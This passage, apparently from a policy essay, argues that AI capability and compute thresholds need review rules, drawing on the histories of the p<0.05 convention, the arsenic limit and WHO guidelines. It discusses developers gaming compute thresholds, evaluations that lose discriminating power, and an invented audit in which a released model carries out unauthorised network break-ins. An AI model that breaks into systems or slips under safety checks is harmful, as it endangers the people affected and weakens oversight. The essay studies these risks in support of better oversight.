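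Lakens and colleagues have the better case in principle, but their proposal makes a lot of work for authors and reviewers. A researcher who finds it hard to justify a significance level will probably write a paragraph defending 0.05, which is still the usual level in psychology and medicine. The two camps agreed that the convention was badly justified, but their disagreement about what should replace it made it easier to keep.

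There is some direct evidence that researchers aim for p-values below the 0.05 threshold. Masicampo and Lalande (2012) collected 3,627 p-values from three psychology journals and reported an unusual number just below 0.05. Lakens later disputed their analysis, so the size of the excess is uncertain. A larger problem is that researchers often don't publish results above 0.05, which removes much of the evidence needed to estimate how often published results are wrong.

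Some fields did revise their thresholds in response to evidence. Geneticists who search the whole genome for links to a disease use a significance level of 5 × 10⁻⁸, because earlier claims kept failing to replicate and because they are in effect running about a million tests at once. They got the figure by dividing 0.05 by a million, so the new threshold still depends on the old convention.

### The arsenic limit

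In 1942 the US Public Health Service set a limit of 50 micrograms of arsenic per litre for water supplied to interstate travellers. It did not base the limit on any study of cancer from drinking water. In 1962 the service advised suppliers to stay below 10 micrograms where they had a better source, but kept 50 as the maximum. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) adopted 50 as an "interim" standard in 1975 and kept it until 2001.

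By 1975 there was serious evidence that the limit was too high. In 1968 Tseng and colleagues published a survey of 40,421 people in south-western Taiwan, where villagers drank water high in arsenic from deep wells. They found 428 cases of skin cancer, and the disease was more common where the water contained more arsenic. In the 1980s, researchers studying the same region linked arsenic to deaths from cancers of the bladder, lung, liver and kidney. In northern Chile, where residents of one city drank heavily contaminated water from 1958 to 1970, Smith and colleagues estimated in 1998 that arsenic accounted for about 7 per cent of deaths among people over 30.

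American officials had reason to be cautious about these studies. The Taiwanese villagers were poor, their diet may have made them more vulnerable to arsenic, and many drank water containing several hundred micrograms of it per litre. Analysts had to extrapolate from these much higher doses to estimate the risk at 50 micrograms per litre. The EPA's own study of communities in Utah, published in 1999, found no excess of bladder or lung cancer, though it followed only about 4,000 people.

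But uncertainty about the exact risk was not a reason to choose 50 over another number. In 1986 Congress told the EPA to revise the standard by 1989, and the agency missed the deadline. The World Health Organization lowered its guideline to a provisional 10 in 1993. Congress gave the EPA a new timetable in 1996. In 1999 a National Research Council panel concluded that 50 did not adequately protect the public, and that the combined lifetime risk of cancer at that level could be about 1 in 100. If risk rises in proportion to dose, the risk at 10 would be about 1 in 500.

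Cost was the main reason for the final delay. The EPA proposed a limit of 5 in June 2000 and issued one of 10 the following January. It thought 3 was technically feasible but judged that the benefits would not justify the cost, much of which would fall on small water systems. For a limit of 10, it estimated that costs would be roughly $180 million to $206 million a year and that the benefits it could price would be $140 million to $198 million a year. The incoming Bush administration suspended the rule in March 2001 and asked for another review. The reviewers found that the risks were higher than the EPA had assumed, and in October the administration kept the limit of 10.

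Compliance records did little to change the limit. Water companies had tested for arsenic for decades, but their results showed only which supplies exceeded 50 micrograms per litre, not whether people who drank water at 40 were getting cancer. That evidence came from countries where people had drunk much more contaminated water and suffered terribly. Regulators of a new technology should not rely on a disaster abroad to provide the evidence for correcting their thresholds.

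### Do AI thresholds show the same signs?

The oldest AI compute threshold in law or policy dates only from October 2023, too recently for a mistake in one to have lasted decades. But there are already some early signs of thresholds becoming fixed without evidence.

Copying is the clearest way that thresholds become fixed without evidence. The threshold of 10²⁶ operations in President Biden's revoked executive order was only a stopgap, but it is now in state law in California and New York. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues write that California's SB 53 has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, and they hope California's experience will inform federal policy. Legislators have good reasons to borrow a framework that seems to work, but they tend to take the number as well. Companies copy capability thresholds less. OpenAI and Anthropic, for instance, chose very different speeds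 at which automated research would become critical.

Companies do not yet seem attached to the compute thresholds. When Schuett and colleagues asked whether such thresholds should be used to identify systems that need further scrutiny, private-sector respondents leaned slightly against (average −0.17), while the others were in favour (0.79). If the companies now covered by the 10²⁵ threshold begin to defend it against revision, perhaps because it burdens smaller rivals, that will be a sign that they have become attached to it. Reluctance to amend a threshold is easier to see. By April 2026, for example, the European Commission had still not committed to updating its figure.

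#### Models sized to stay under the line

No developer is publicly known to have made a model smaller to stay under the 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ compute threshold. Several respondents to the public consultation that accompanied the survey predicted that compute thresholds would be easy to game.

Chipmakers offer a precedent. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of powerful AI chips that could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, a version of its A100 chip that exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second. A year later American officials rewrote the rule so that slowing the connection no longer exempted a chip. Nvidia had broken no law, and the officials could see what it had done because chipmakers publish their specifications.

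Developers of AI models often do not publish how much computation they used in training. If a company deliberately stopped a training run at 9 × 10²⁴ operations, an outsider whose estimate was off by up to a factor of 2.2 might put it anywhere from 4 × 10²⁴ to 2 × 10²⁵, which could be on either side of the European threshold of 10²⁵. Errors of this size would hide a cluster of models just below the threshold. The lack of evidence that companies aim for that range is therefore only weak reassurance, and regulators with access to the true figures are much better placed to check.

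The best-documented near miss for a capability threshold is a counterexample. Claude Opus 4 scored just below the cut-off in Anthropic's trial of weapons planning, but Anthropic applied the stronger safeguards anyway.

#### Tests that no longer discriminate

A test is useful only if dangerous and harmless models get different results. Suppose experts give a model a 10 per cent chance of being dangerous, and that 95 per cent of dangerous models but only 20 per cent of harmless ones exceed the cut-off on some test. If the model exceeds it, the chance of danger rises to about 35 per cent. Now suppose that a few years later every dangerous model and 95 per cent of harmless ones exceed the cut-off. The same result then raises the chance only from 10 to 10.5 per cent. A company that keeps running the test and reporting the score learns almost nothing about whether its model is dangerous.

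Some of the biology tests that OpenAI and Anthropic still report have reached roughly this point, whereas OpenAI replaced its outdated hacking tests within weeks. The difference probably has more to do with how hard the tests are to replace than with habit, because a company can build a new hacking test from published flaws, while a better biology test may require a laboratory and a year's work. Both companies have at least kept their biology safeguards on, and keeping them unnecessarily is safer for the public than removing them too soon.

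#### Nobody has to look below the line

A law that sets a compute threshold generally does not require developers to test models below it for severe risks. If the 10²⁶ threshold in the American state laws is too high, the evidence would come from models that those laws do not require anyone to examine. One participant in the consultation warned that a threshold set too high would be "a decorative measure rather than a meaningful indicator of risk".

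Some evidence still arrives, such as the US government's tests of DeepSeek's models. Academics and independent evaluators also test small models because they are cheap and easy to get. AI has more of this outside evidence than drinking water had in 1960. But these testers choose models that interest them, and can rarely afford the laboratory trials that would provide the most evidence about weapons.

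### The defence of fixed lines

People can accept most of this history and still prefer fixed thresholds. A water company builds a treatment plant to use for decades, and it could not plan sensibly if the limit changed every other year. A developer planning a long training run is in a similar position. A somewhat wrong threshold that is known in advance may do less harm than a better one introduced halfway through the run.

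A fixed line is also easier to enforce. California's officials adopted the four-fifths rule because their staff could apply it with simple arithmetic. A more accurate test would have protected no one if staff couldn't run it. The same reasoning supports training compute thresholds. One respondent to the consultation valued training compute as "a single, clear, and objective metric", and others praised such thresholds as simple and externally verifiable. A company can argue for months about whether its safeguards are "adequate", but it has much less room to dispute whether a figure in its records exceeds a legal threshold.

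The strongest argument for a fixed threshold is that it is hard to loosen when it becomes inconvenient. A researcher who may choose between 0.05 and 0.10 after seeing the results is in effect using 0.10, even if the paper reports 0.05. Lakens and colleagues address this by asking researchers to choose in advance. Anthropic twice loosened its rules when one of its models was close to the relevant threshold. The stricter arsenic limit was nearly lost in a similar way. After the EPA reopened the limit, the proposed figure doubled from 5 to 10 in seven months, and a new administration then suspended the 10. The country might have kept the old limit of 50 if the last review had been less alarming.

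These advantages are real, but a fixed number has them even when it is wrong, so whether they justify keeping it depends on how wrong it is. The EPA estimated that the limit of 10 would prevent about 21 to 30 deaths a year from bladder and lung cancer. If the agency had set the same limit by its 1989 deadline, twelve years earlier, it would eventually have prevented roughly 250 to 360 more deaths. Predictability helped water companies, but it is hard to believe that this justified so many deaths, especially as Congress could have given the companies years of notice.

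A threshold can also keep all three advantages while it is being studied. A water company can plan around a limit while doctors study people whose water meets it, and an inspector can enforce a figure that everyone knows is under examination. The experts in the survey rated it almost equally important that thresholds be enforceable (1.46) and future-proof (1.47), by which the organisers meant frequently updated.

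## Review rules that keep thresholds open to evidence

Review rules must let a threshold change when the evidence requires it, but not merely because the threshold has become inconvenient. These aims conflict, because any procedure that makes an honest correction easier also makes a convenient one easier. America's old arsenic limit was too hard to change, while company frameworks are too easy to change because the companies can rewrite them at will.

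Outsiders can rarely tell why someone wants to change a threshold, so useful rules cover things outsiders can check, such as when a change happens, what evidence supports it and who approves it.

### The available rules

Lawrence McCray, Kenneth Oye and Arthur Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, looked for American health, safety and environmental programmes that both revise their rules in response to new knowledge and take steps to produce that knowledge, and found few. Regulators easily neglect producing the knowledge. A company that promises to reconsider a threshold every January but pays for no new tests will have the same evidence each time and will probably reach the same answer.

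A review date is the simplest rule, and the easiest to satisfy by renewing the threshold after a quick look. An expiry date is stronger because missing it has a consequence. But if the threshold lapses on that date, a company can get rid of it by doing nothing. A safer rule applies a stricter threshold until somebody completes the review, which gives the company a reason to finish it.

A company can also say in advance which findings would make it raise or lower a threshold. For example, it might promise to lower its hacking threshold if any model below that threshold carries out a real attack. The company could still dispute the facts of such an attack, but it would find it harder to claim that they don't matter.

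Publishing a reason for every change lets critics test the reason, if it is specific enough to be proved wrong. Requiring approval from someone with no stake in the release guards against the most obvious motive for a bad change. A stake can include reputation as well as money, since people who chose a threshold may not want to admit that they chose badly. A framework can also require better evidence for loosening a threshold than for tightening it. This is the most contentious of the rules, and none of the three leading companies has adopted it for its thresholds.

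### Drinking water, lead and air

The World Health Organization marks some of its drinking-water guideline values as provisional and uses letters to show why. "P" means that the health evidence is uncertain. "A" means that the value the evidence supports is too low for laboratories to measure, and "T" means that it is too low for treatment plants to achieve. Readers can therefore see whether better medical research or better equipment is needed to settle the number. A company could mark its capability thresholds in the same way, separating those with a doubtful threat model from those with a poor test.

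Uranium shows that a provisional value can go up. In 1998 the WHO started from a study of rats, which suggested a tolerable intake of 0.6 micrograms a day per kilogram of body weight. That is 36 micrograms for a 60-kilogram adult. It allowed a tenth of this to come from water and assumed that people drink two litres a day, so the limit was

36 × 0.1 / 2 = 1.8,

or about 2 micrograms per litre. By 2004 the WHO had concluded that most people get little uranium from anything else. It let water account for 80 per cent of the tolerable intake, and the same calculation gave 14.4, which it rounded to 15. In 2011 it switched to studies of people who drank water naturally high in uranium, and raised the value to 30. It still calls the value provisional.

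The WHO guideline rose fifteenfold in 13 years, and anyone can see which assumption changed in each revision. The WHO had an advantage over an AI company because it does not sell water and its guideline values are not binding until a government adopts them.

In 1986 an expert committee of the WHO and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization set a provisional tolerable intake of lead for children at 25 micrograms a week per kilogram of body weight, and in 1993 it extended the figure to adults. In 2010 the committee reviewed the figure and estimated that this intake would lower a child's IQ by at least 3 points and raise an adult's blood pressure. It withdrew the figure and set no new one because it could not identify a level at which these effects began.

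The WHO had used that intake to derive its guideline of 10 micrograms of lead per litre of drinking water. After the withdrawal, it kept the guideline but changed the justification, explaining that lower concentrations were hard to achieve. By saying so openly, the WHO warned readers not to treat 10 micrograms per litre as safe. AI companies may also need to set a threshold on practical grounds, and say so, if the danger from a capability turns out to rise smoothly, with no natural place for a threshold.

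American air quality standards show that setting a review date does not by itself ensure timely reviews. Since 1977 the Clean Air Act has required the EPA to review the standards every five years with advice from an independent scientific committee, and the agency may not consider cost when it sets them. Yet the EPA kept its 1978 limit for lead in air until 2008, when it cut the limit by 90% after campaigners had sued and a judge had imposed a deadline. It finished reviews of its standards for fine particles in 1987, 1997, 2006, 2012 and 2020, or about every eight years.

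The deadline still helped, because it gave outsiders grounds to sue. The American Lung Association won the court order that led to the 1997 review, in which the EPA set its first limits for the smallest particles. Those limits relied heavily on two large studies of death rates in American cities, and industry groups objected that the raw data were private. The Health Effects Institute, which the EPA and carmakers fund jointly, obtained the data, reanalysed them and in 2000 largely confirmed the results. Planned adaptation includes this kind of reanalysis, which a review deadline alone cannot provide.

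Review procedures also need protection from the people who run them. In 2018 the EPA disbanded a panel of experts on particle pollution, and two years later it left its particle limits unchanged. Under the next administration it reconsidered that decision, and in 2024 it lowered the yearly limit from 12 micrograms per cubic metre to 9. In November 2025, after another change of administration, the agency asked a court to strike down the new limit, arguing that it had been set without the full review the Clean Air Act requires. Whether or not that argument is right, a standard is easier for a successor to undo if the regulator skipped review steps when tightening it.

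### What the companies have adopted

| Rule | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review date | None for thresholds | Yearly for its legal framework, "periodically" for the Preparedness Framework | Yearly, or sooner if the framework proves inadequate |
| Expiry date | None | None | None |
| Findings named in advance | None | None for thresholds | None for critical levels |
| Published reason | Change log for every version | Justification within 30 days, for its legal framework | Short list of changes for the latest version |
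| Who approves or reviews changes | Board, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Board committee oversees material changes to its legal framework | "Appropriate corporate governance bodies" |
| Higher standard for loosening thresholds | None | None | None |

Google has the best record on timing. It promises a yearly review and has published the four versions of its framework less than nine months apart. But it does not name the bodies that review the changes, and its list of past versions gives only dates for the second and third.

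OpenAI's yearly review covers only its legal framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. California's SB 53 requires large developers to review such a framework every year and to justify material changes within 30 days. The state's attorney general can seek penalties from a developer that does not follow its own framework. The Preparedness Framework, which contains the High and Critical thresholds, has no fixed review date. When OpenAI began rewriting it in August 2026, most of the document dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). A review the previous winter might have found its gaps before OpenAI had a Critical model to release. OpenAI intends to involve outside organisations as its approach develops.

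A proper statement of reasons would also have to explain why OpenAI's two documents use nearly the same cybersecurity levels for very different amounts of harm. The second and third tiers in the governance framework repeat the Preparedness Framework's definitions of High and Critical almost word for word. But the governance framework covers incidents that kill more than 50 people or do $1 billion of damage, while the Preparedness Framework covers thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. If OpenAI had derived its levels from the harm it wanted to prevent, the governance framework would probably have lower ones.

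Anthropic publishes the fullest record of revisions. It keeps every past version of its policy online, usually with the changes marked, and its August *Risk Report* (2026) has sections on both thresholds it had recently changed. But the current policy drops the 2025 promise to reconsider all thresholds whenever the company upgraded its safeguards, which was a sensible trigger for a review. Anthropic says it aims not to weaken its roadmap goals merely because it cannot meet them, and it could apply the same aim to thresholds. It could also require the Trust to approve any loosening of a threshold. This would be a modest step, because the Trust already approves the choice of external reviewers.

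*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed on 10 November 2026, in a filing for its planned share offering, that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. The company based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the policy counts a doubling of progress that Anthropic expects as well as one it observes.

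The July version of Anthropic's policy was still in force when Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December, so the company had at least declared a threshold met without first rewriting the threshold. The declaration may have less effect than it seems to, because the duty to get an outside review of a heavily redacted Risk Report applies only when a particular model has crossed the threshold, and Anthropic has not said that Mythos 5.2 has done so. Tying the duty to the declaration instead would close this gap.

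### A worked threshold entry

Suppose a company sets a threshold for attacks on hospitals and publishes the following entry. All the figures are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Capability | Taking over a mid-sized hospital's computer network without human help, in at least 1 attempt in 20 |
| Level | A score of 30 on a test of 100 simulated networks, with safeguards off |
| Response | Identity checks on customers before release |
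| Reason | At a score of 30, experts see a 2 per cent chance that a model has the capability, and they rate a miss 49 times as bad as a false alarm |
| Quality of evidence | Low: the opinions of 12 experts, with no laboratory or field data |
| Owner | The head of security testing, who proposes changes to an outside panel |
| Review date | 1 February each year; if the review is three months late, the level falls to 20 until it is finished |
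| Trigger for lowering the level | Any evidence that puts the chance above 2 per cent for a model scoring less than 30; the change takes effect at once and lasts six months unless the panel renews it |
| Trigger for raising the level | An outside laboratory sees 60 attempts in a row fail on a realistic copy of a hospital network, using a model that scores just below the proposed level |

The 2 per cent comes from the formula for acting under uncertainty, since 1/(1 + 49) is 0.02.

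In April an auditor examines a model that scored 24 and that the company had released without identity checks. The experts had given the model a 1 per cent chance of having the capability. The company had predicted about 5 unauthorised break-ins, of any kind, in 50,000 runs, and the auditor finds 14. In 5 of the 14, an engineer had switched off a protection that the prediction assumed, so the auditor refers those 5 to the security team and sets them aside.

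The other nine break-ins are weak evidence. If the prediction of five was right, chance alone would produce nine or more about 7 per cent of the time. But the panel thinks a model with the capability would cause about 10, and a count of nine is 3.45 times as likely when 10 are expected as when five are. The odds of danger therefore rise from 1 to 99 to 3.45 to 99, a probability of 3.4 per cent. This exceeds 2 per cent, so the level falls to 20 and the company adds identity checks.

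In June the company hires a laboratory to see whether the model can break into a copy of a hospital network. The first 20 attempts all fail. A model with a 5 per cent chance of success on each attempt would have a 36 per cent chance of failing all 20 (0.95²⁰), so the probability of danger drops to 1.2 per cent. The company asks the panel to restore the level of 30.

The panel refuses because the entry requires 60 failures, although the company is right on the formula alone. That number is justified because the company chose the laboratory, and could have hired three and submitted only the best result. If the model were dangerous, the chance that at least one of three laboratories would see 20 failures in a row is about 74 per cent, compared with about 13 per cent for 60 in a row.

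By August the laboratory has completed 60 attempts without a success, so the audit's warning has failed to replicate, and the probability of danger is below 0.2 per cent. But the laboratory tested a model that scored 24, and its results show little about a model that scores 29. The panel therefore raises the level from 20 to 25, publishes its calculation and upgrades its rating of the evidence from low to moderate quality. The company can seek a level of 30 when it has a stronger model to test.

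### Objections to the rules

One could object that the worked example counts caution twice. The formula already treats a miss as 49 times as bad as a false alarm, and would have restored the old level after 11 failed attempts, so the other 49 attempts look like pure delay. Such a bias can also add up over repeated reviews. If a threshold is in the right place, and each yearly review has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly tightening it and a 1 per cent chance of wrongly loosening it, the chance of at least one wrongful tightening in ten years is 65 per cent. Useful models would then face restrictions for no good reason.

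This objection is correct about evidence that nobody has selected. The case for an unequal standard is that the party asking to loosen a threshold usually also pays for the tests and can choose which ones to show, so the extra demand should shrink as the evidence becomes more independent. If the panel had picked the laboratory and made it register its plan in advance, 20 failures would have been enough. Tightening based on weak evidence should also expire unless somebody confirms that evidence, as in the entry, so that false alarms do not become permanent. The WHO's uranium guideline shows that an organisation can loosen a cautious limit when it keeps reviewing the evidence.

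A list of findings that trigger a review could also miss new dangers. Anthropic made a similar point about fixed tests when it gave them up in 2024. Probably nobody would have listed 1,200 agents meeting on a message board as a reason to revisit a hacking threshold. A company can add a general duty to review, like Google's duty to act when it has reason to think its framework inadequate. The general duty needs a limit, because a company could also use it to loosen a threshold for a reason it had just thought of. An unexpected finding should be enough to tighten a threshold temporarily, but loosening one should require findings that the company named beforehand.

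The practical objection is that staff cannot comply with rules that keep changing. Anthropic put five versions of its policy into force in the 134 days up to 8 July 2026, and three of them changed the definition of automated AI research. An engineer preparing a test in March could have found in April that it measured the wrong thing. Rigid rules also cause problems. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had replaced some placeholder tests without amending the policy, although an ambiguous passage may have required an amendment. It concluded that its policy needed more flexibility.

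Most of this difficulty comes from treating every change alike. Anthropic argued persuasively that its best tests change too often for the board to approve each one. Testers should be free to replace an indicator at any time if they record the change and run the old and new tests side by side at least once. Changes to the threshold level can wait for the yearly review unless a trigger occurs sooner, and a company can give notice of any change that isn't urgent. Auditors can work with several versions if they know which one applied on a given day, which Anthropic's public archive already shows.
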